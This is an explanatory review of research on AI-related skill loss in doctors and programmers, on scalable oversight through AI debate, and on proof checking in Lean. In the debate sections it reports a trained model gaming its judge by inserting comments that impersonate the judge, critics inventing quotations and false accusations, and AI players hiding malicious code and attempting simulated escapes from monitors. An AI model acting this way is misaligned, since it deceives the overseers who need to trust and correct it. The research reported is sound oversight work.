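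The lack of a significant decline in other measures is weaker evidence against real skill loss than it seems, though Margondai and colleagues report that some critics find the two difficult to reconcile. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of 20%, almost the same as the 21% relative drop in the detection rate. The drop wasn't statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

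Budzyń and colleagues argue that their result also casts doubt on trials that found a benefit from AI. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, the examinations without AI in those trials don't represent ordinary care well. The second period of the Polish data, taken alone, would suggest that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Zhou replies that judging how much this matters requires checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI before. Budzyń and colleagues' argument follows the same logic as the hypothetical hospital trial, but it depends on a loss of skill that the Polish study couldn't firmly establish.

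In one of several letters the journal printed about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". They suggest that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as generating a hypothesis. They compare it to a 2016 aviation study that found automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. That finding fits poorly with the results from Casner and colleagues.

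### A second trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each doctor did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then a series with it, then another without it. Together they did 5,013. Seven had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Doctors can judge a polyp's size by eye, without waiting for laboratory results.

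| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 7% lower than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland is therefore unlikely for them. But these doctors had not benefited from the AI while using it. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some disliked it, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

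The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, the odds of detection barely change. Patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make finding a polyp more likely, which could hide a modest decline. The study also had no group that never used AI. On average, these doctors' examinations in the last phase came about 17 months after those in the first. If they would normally have improved in that time, a flat result might mean the AI had held them back.

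Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because they tested doctors at different points in their use of AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the decline among the Polish doctors was real, it may have been a habit of attention that fades after doctors stop using AI, but it is also possible that they never lost anything.

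A third study counts against the idea that working sometimes with AI and sometimes without it is enough to cause harm. Okumura and colleagues, whose results Pedersen and colleagues summarise, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their detection rates when they worked without it. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, and the study doesn't show how they would have done if AI had never been introduced.

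The evidence that AI deskills doctors comes mainly from one Polish study, whose result has a plausible rival explanation. Two later studies found no decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on the question. A good trial would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI, and test everyone's unaided detection while the others use AI and again several months after they stop.

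### Programmers and puzzle solvers

Never-skilling is easier to study in an experiment, because researchers can give beginners a task that none of them has learned. Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with a programming library that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Scientific American.

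The engineers with AI did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. Everyone was new to the library, so the engineers with AI had learned less from the task rather than lost a skill they already had. The researchers assigned people at random, so differences in ability or motivation are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Anthropic also had no obvious commercial reason to want the result. But 52 people is a small sample, and a quiz after a single task can't show whether the engineers with AI would have caught up after a month of using the library.

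Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, note that Shen and Tamkin found some ways of using the assistant that preserved learning, and that people using it in these ways stayed mentally engaged with the problem. They also describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up sooner. Lower persistence could matter well beyond the task, because a person who gives up quickly gets less practice at the next hard problem.

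Wu and colleagues ran their own experiment with logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some of them could ask for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the group. The researchers called the helper an AI, but it was a simulation that was always right. They analysed data from 124 people, all with at least an undergraduate degree.

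| Group | Improvement in correct placements per minute |
|---|---|
| No help available | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

Every group got better at the puzzles, but the group with cheap help improved by about a third less than the group with no help. Never-skilling would produce this pattern, but the statistical evidence is weak. If help made no difference to learning, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still turn up almost one time in ten. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who'd had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none.

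The people who asked for help did worse at the end than those who didn't, at 3.42 correct placements per minute compared with 3.86. That comparison isn't randomised, and people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask. Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating each person's initial ability. After this adjustment, how often someone asked for help didn't predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working on each puzzle alone before asking did. Thinking first may protect learning, or people who were already getting better at the puzzles may have chosen to think for longer.

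When the researchers used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last one, they overestimated the people who had used help and underestimated those who hadn't. This matters to anyone who manages trainees, because assisted work can make a trainee look more skilled than she is.

### Brain activity during essay writing

A widely reported 2025 preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tool. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the people using the language model, and in the first session 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most. It is small and not peer-reviewed, and Kohrs and colleagues (2026) have published a critique of its analysis and reporting. The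 results could also occur without any change in how well people write on their own, because someone who has a machine write most of an essay will naturally think less and remember less of the text.

### The evidence against skill loss

The record on earlier tools is more encouraging than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of calculators in schools, from 1986 and 2003, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies. The reviews found that students who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem solving.

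Whether calculators are a good comparison for AI depends on what the student still has to do. A calculator multiplies two numbers, but the student has to realise that the problem calls for multiplication. A language model can read the problem, choose the method and write out the answer. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over composing thoughts, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

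A 2025 analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults found that people who used more everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. If relying on devices caused general mental decline, one would expect the opposite. But the same pattern would appear if people stopped using computers because their memory was starting to fail, as some may do. The analysis also concerns general mental decline, and a person can lose a specific skill, such as reading a map, without it.

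A 2020 study, also in Margondai and colleagues' review, found that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and that it declined more steeply over three years. Satellite navigation therefore seems a less encouraging case than calculators. One difference is that students usually use calculators in classes meant to teach them mathematics, while people don't use satellite navigation to learn the way.

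AI can also be used to teach. Some Go professionals and chess grandmasters who studied superhuman programs played better afterwards, without the program's help. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that assistance designed for learning can help when it supports a person's understanding and doesn't let her skip the task. They note that the effect of AI help in chess depends on whether it tells a player which move to make or directs her attention to something on the board. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between AI that replaces a student's effort and AI that leaves her to try and revise the work herself. They cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to a generative AI tool did better than students who never had it, but did worse than those students when the tool was unavailable. They argue that AI need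 not have this effect if students still try and revise the work themselves.

The question "does AI harm learning?" is therefore too broad. The logic-puzzle helper gave away part of the answer, which made it very unlike a tutor. A tutor that asks to see a student's attempt before commenting on it would leave her with most of the practice. The same chatbot can give answers or tutor, and the student usually decides which, but she has no reason to choose practice if she thinks she has already mastered the task. Tsim and colleagues doubt that beginners are well placed to choose, citing a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

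### How long the effects last

A drop in performance without the AI can have at least three causes. The person may be out of the habit of making an effort, in which case she should recover within days. She may have forgotten the skill and need retraining, or she may never have learned it.

The Polish study can't separate the first two, because the doctors kept going back to the AI. The Norwegian trial is the best evidence on what remains after a long break from AI, and it found no significant loss. Wu and colleagues tested people within a single session that typically lasted 56 minutes, too short for anyone to forget much. The accountants had clearly forgotten things, but they'd had more than ten years to do so. Language models good enough to do much of a professional's work have existed for only a few years, so nobody can have run a ten-year study of them yet.

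The effects found in the short studies of learners may still matter in the long run. An engineer who learns less from one task can make up for it on the next, but if she does every task with AI for five years, the small shortfalls may add up. Or they might level off, because she will sometimes have to work things out for herself when the AI gets stuck. As the systems improve, this will happen less often.

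### Which losses matter

Many skills can disappear without harm. Few people today can use a slide rule, and engineering hasn't suffered. If a machine does a task reliably and people don't need the skill for anything else, the time they would have spent practicing it is better spent elsewhere.

Losing a skill can be worth accepting. Suppose AI raises the detection rate in colonoscopies from 28% to 34%, but doctors' rate without it falls from 28% to 22%. Average detection still improves as long as the AI is on for more than half of the examinations. If it is off for only one in a hundred, the average is 33.9%, and the lost skill makes almost no difference. This calculation suits a system whose failures are obvious and harmless. If the screen goes blank, for example, the hospital can rebook the patient. A pilot can't postpone a flight that is already in the air, so her skill matters even if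 she needs it only once in her career.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor contributes nothing while the AI is on. In a letter printed alongside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about doctors who wait for the machine's markings and stop searching for themselves. These doctors may miss growths that the AI can't detect. Finding those growths is how a doctor can still improve on a system that is better than she is overall. If she stops finding them, her average score with the AI may not show it for a long time.

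A lost skill matters for oversight only if people need it to judge the machine's work. Someone who forgets how to find the factors of 8051 can still check an answer by multiplying. But a radiologist checks the machine's reading of a scan by reading the scan herself, so if she loses that skill, she can no longer check the machine's work.

Programming is somewhere in between. A person who can't write a program can still run it and see whether it works, but to know why it fails, or whether it will fail next year, she must be able to reason about the code. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested this ability with questions about errors, and the engineers with AI did worst on those questions. Pilots also seem to have kept their ability to handle the aircraft better than their ability to diagnose a failure. In both cases, the weakness was in a skill that a supervisor needs.

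Failing to form a skill may prove a more serious problem than losing one, because a programmer who learned before AI and has grown rusty at least knows what it is like to understand code, and may notice when she no longer does. Rinta-Kahila fears that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience, and he expects the same in accounting and law. An employer who looks only at the code that junior staff produce with AI won't be able to tell whether they understand it. Shen and Tamkin tested the understanding of the engineers in their study by asking them questions about what they had just built.

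## Can people check work they could not have done?

Someone who has never written a program can still recognise a bug if a colleague tells her which button to press and she sees the wrong total appear. She needed help to find the bug, but she could confirm it herself. Researchers who work on scalable oversight want AI systems to give people this kind of help in supervising systems that outperform them.

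Some researchers hope that judging work is easier than producing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this hope to answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice alone. That person may recognise a flaw once someone points it out, and if they can't tell whether the criticism is fair, someone else may be able to show them what is wrong with it.

### Splitting work into smaller checks

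One approach is to break a task into parts that a person can judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take her a manageable time to solve. For example, one reviewer of a 300-page bridge design might compare the load figures with the traffic survey while another looks up the strength of the steel.

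Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can't take in the whole schedule, but she can easily check whether one speaker is due in two rooms at once. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and she checks one at random, she will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. Because she picks at random, the AI can't steer her away from the fault.

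Checking a random sample doesn't save a reviewer much work if the fault is in only one place. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, she would have to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Small checks are much more effective when many different checks would reveal the same mistake. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The reviewer can choose a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most once in 32.

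More checks also give a person more chances to make a mistake. If she does each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the work at the first failure, correct work will pass five checks about 90% of the time, but fifty checks only about 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how reliably people do such checks, since their simulations used only AI models.

The small checks also have to add up to a sound verdict on the whole. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders's team in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Officials could check hundreds of details in the forty-year pension plan and still miss that two sensible measures would undermine each other.

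### AI critics

A person can also have another AI read all of the work and tell her where to look, instead of dividing it up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that AI critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though critics sometimes invent problems. Earlier research found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether criticism gets easier or harder overall as models improve.

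Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger one's answers. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In some runs, the stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. For three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers.

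The critic made no difference for the other two pairs. In those pairs, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, summarising the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense. If a human judge simply believes the critic, they are deferring to it instead of to the original system. AI help can also make people worse at correcting the AI's errors, as it did for the raters who saw Claude's arguments.

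### How a debate narrows a dispute

In debate, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which system won. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say researchers have to test this claim for each setting.

Suppose an AI called Alice says that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are really 172. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but she doesn't have time to test them all. She asks Alice to split her total into a count for each half of the range, and checks that they add up to 173. At least one of the two counts must be wrong. A second AI, Bob, says which one, and Alice has to split that count in the same way.

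| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 961 to 1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 993 to 1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,002 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that 7 × 143 = 1,001, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have challenged whichever count included it. If she had told the truth from the start, every count Bob challenged would have been correct and he would have lost. The judge never needs to know the true counts in the right-hand column. The method also scales well, since a range up to a trillion needs only about 40 splits.

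*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar debate might work for a large change to a computer program. The reviewing AI claims one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The coding AI traces the calculation to show that the result is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute in a minute by looking up the version number.

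A person who judges a debate between AIs about a bug may learn which AI was right but still not know how the rest of the program works. Debate can therefore help her contribute a correct verdict without giving her enough understanding to explain the work to the people it affects.

### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if it needs a very long time. One such problem is deciding which side would win a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly.

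Without an opponent, an AI can convince such a judge only by giving her evidence that she can check directly, as with the factors of a large number. Computer scientists call the problems where this works NP, and most of them believe that PSPACE is much larger. Debate reaches further because Alice has to survive every possible objection. If q is the question, x₁, x₂ and so on are Alice's statements, and y₁, y₂ and so on are Bob's, then Alice is right exactly when

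there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = yes.

In a debate, the judge decides who won after hearing only one of an enormous number of possible exchanges. That exchange is enough if both sides choose their best statements. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge a Go move by AlphaZero can watch two copies of the program play out the game, then count the score.

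The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge follows a rule suited to the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and don't expect any practical system to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve in principle, but a human judge may not be good enough to meet the theorem's assumptions.

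Later theorists have made the assumptions less extreme. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, and a person must judge only a fixed number of points. Someone checking a contract, for example, could read the same small number of sentences however long the contract is. But the debaters must first write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that if an efficient debate can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to look at only a few points in the transcript, and doubling the size of the problem adds only a fixed number more. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar guarantees with one AI and no opponent.

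### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could refute Alice because he knew the number of primes in every range. Suppose instead that Alice gives a thousand-step argument for a conclusion Bob knows is false. One step must be wrong, but Bob can't find it in a practical amount of time, and perhaps Alice can't either. If the judge expects Bob to name the faulty step, Alice wins with a bad argument. If the judge lets Bob win without naming one, he can defeat good arguments in the same way.

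Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater can turn an easy question into subquestions that are too hard for anyone to answer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also occurred in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate in reply. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the mistake. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins. So if Alice has hidden a mistake where neither of them can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that they are unreasonable.

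An honest Bob can provably win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. But Bob can now doubt many claims at once, which can let him defeat an honest Alice too. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance. At 99% per step, that falls to about 37%. A person probably can't tell 99% from 99.9%, so they can't tell whether to accept the conclusion.

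For this reason, the guarantee for an honest Alice requires "stability", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims mustn't have a large effect on the main claim. A program with many overlapping tests might meet this condition, since doubts about one test wouldn't matter much. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This makes it safer than earlier kinds of debate but less useful, and it may reject many of the long, delicate arguments for which people most need help. Software can check every step of a fully formal proof, but few business plans or medical recommendations take that form. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which created an error in the main theorem that three of the authors later found and fixed.

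### Judges who make the same mistakes

Debate can also fail when judges make predictable mistakes. Asking several judges helps if their mistakes are random, but if they all prefer longer answers, a dishonest debater can write more. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. A debater might need a true premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, and the debate might end before he can persuade the judge.

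Wrong verdicts may do even more harm when developers train a model on them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model a learner whose only feedback is who won each debate, never the right answer. They construct problems where the learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from examples, a learner can limit the damage from k wrong labels to slightly more than k extra mistakes over a long run. These are worst cases, and the researchers don't estimate how common they are in practice.

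Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote, training judges, or finding out which questions people can judge reliably. A majority vote doesn't help if all the judges hold the same false belief. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a diverse jury might protect against systematic errors, because its members are less likely to share the same weakness.

### Knowledge that comes from experience

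The theory of debate mostly treats an AI as a person with more computing power. Lechner and colleagues think the main difference between people and advanced AI is more likely to be that AI systems have learned facts about the world that people haven't. For example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an extremely hard computing problem, probably by having learned what natural proteins tend to look like.

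Knowledge like this may not break down into steps that a judge can test. Suppose an AI trained on millions of patient records predicts that a man who seems healthy will have a stroke within a year. The prediction might rest on a faint pattern across hundreds of measurements. Two debaters could argue about that pattern indefinitely without reaching a fact that a doctor judging the debate could look up.

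Bob could still ask how often the pattern had predicted strokes in a separate set of records, and the doctor could check the answer without understanding the pattern. This test works only if such records exist and the doctor can trust them. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Without a test, the doctor has to rely on the system to report honestly what it knows.

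Debaters might also learn more by working together. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that two cooperating debaters can learn with few mistakes but two opponents can't learn at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a cooperative method on difficult exam questions. Two AI advisers with different answers looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Weaker AI judges then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

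However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. They also show that when the advisers usually end up agreeing, the result depends mainly on the advisers and very little on the judge. Their method may be a good way to get accurate answers from honest systems, but a person who approved the answers the advisers agreed on wouldn't be much of a safeguard against dishonest systems.

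### Early experiments

In the first experiment on debate, in 2018, an image-recognition program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters chose the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

Experiments with written debates have had mixed results. According to the history in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that may be right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges.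 In the 2023 and 2024 studies, the debaters could read the passage and the judge couldn't.

Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see everything the debaters could. A 2024 study by Kenton's team found that debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge to answer directly. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence in a text the judge couldn't see, rather than from better checking. Finding evidence helps someone who has no time to read a long document, but such gains don't show that debate helps people follow reasoning beyond their ability. Consultancy was also easy to beat in many of these studies because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

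### Human judges with false beliefs

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger test in which people made 507 judgements across five versions of the experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, debated little-known facts about ten developments in science and technology. They argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges were members of the public who weren't experts in the subject, and each saw only one debate.

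The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, a judge might think that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. She would then choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, one that the government had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights and the other that it had only funded exploratory research. She would choose again after reading the debate.

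In the main version, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards, a statistically significant increase. In the consultancy version, a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, although judges became more confident.

This is encouraging, but 57.6% is modest when there are only two options. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so more than half of the rise from 41.3% could have happened without anyone learning the truth. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final figure is about 10 percentage points either way, a range that includes 50%. The consultancy group also started about 10 points higher, so it had less room to improve, and the two groups' final accuracies are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

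The researchers deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs, so the starting figure doesn't show how well the public knows these subjects. But that choice made the study a good test of whether debate can change mistaken people's minds. According to Carro and colleagues, debate changed far more beliefs from false to true than from true to false.

Other results suggest ways to improve human judges' accuracy. When the researchers combined judges' answers in a vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with one another (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). People also had some idea of when they were right. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their judgements were correct, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

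AI judges didn't reliably benefit from debate. When the models weren't told to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers can't assume that an AI judge will respond to a debate as people do, which matters because people can judge only a tiny fraction of the debates that training requires.

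The experiment did not test the hardest kind of oversight. Its questions were difficult because few people know the facts, and none needed a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. A more demanding experiment would give judges all the relevant evidence and ask them about an argument they couldn't have constructed.

### Debate as a training signal

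Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the official answers, but the researchers used them to measure whether the model was really improving.

When the judge received arguments only from the model, the reward it gave kept rising after the model's accuracy had started to fall. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training a model on human approval can likewise raise approval without making its answers more correct.

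Adding a critic, trained to persuade the judge that the answer was wrong, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the official answers. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training went on, whereas without it accuracy declined. This stability is more important than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without an official answer developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

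The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Until Kenton and colleagues limited its length, it won almost every debate by writing more. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. Letting the first model reply in a further round made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will manipulate the judge by default unless researchers restrict them. But a limit of 150 words may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In a separate 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy but taught the critic to make spurious criticisms.

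### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much harder oversight becomes as the system being overseen gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini". In one game, Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In the debate game, the Guard is the judge.

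They compared success in each game with the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The ranking uses Elo ratings, like those of Go players. A gap of 400 points means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. From the trends they found, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across that gap:

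| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is much higher than the other three games', but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. In all four games, the estimated success rate generally fell as the capability gap grew.

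Greater ability didn't have the same effect in every game. In debate, better judges made more accurate decisions, and better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the malicious-code game, greater ability helped Houdinis more than it helped Guards. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write malicious code that worked, though they were no better at disguising it.

These figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often a real system would evade its overseers. They don't show how often people would succeed, because every player was an AI from 2025 or earlier, following instructions to cheat or to prevent cheating. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping.

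The estimates also assume that overseers can work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If a chain had five checks and each succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 59% of the time. People would directly check only the weakest model and might not notice if a later check failed.

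## What does a verified proof leave for people to understand?

When a program that involves no AI can check the work, people don't need a chain of AI overseers. In mathematics, an author can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and such a program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. People can then be almost certain that the theorem is true, even if none of them understands why.

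### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians call such programs proof assistants. OpenAI uses one named Lean. Here is a complete Lean proof that 8051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than one:

```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the statement that there are natural numbers a and b (whole numbers from zero up), both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The second line is the proof, which supplies 83 and 97 and has Lean check whether they meet the conditions. If the author had supplied 83 and 99, Lean would have reported an error.

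Longer proofs combine many steps like this with theorems that other people have already proved. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks the finished proof in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers have to trust the kernel, which experts can inspect, but they don't have to trust the author. They do need to check that the author hasn't added any new axioms or used the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

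Until very recently, writing proofs in this form was "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook (2026) puts it in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI systems can now do much of that work.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose someone stating the theorem above forgot to require that both factors be greater than 1. Lean would accept 1 and 8051 as the answer. The proof would be correct, but it would not show that 8051 has any other factors.

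Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when subtracting them. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no customer is overdrawn, and a programmer writes this as "deposits minus withdrawals is at least 0", using natural numbers. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the theorem would hold even for a customer who had withdrawn twice what she deposited.

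In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), one participant pointed out that an AI system had solved a weaker version of an International Mathematical Olympiad question. That version did not require a proof that the number 19 worked.

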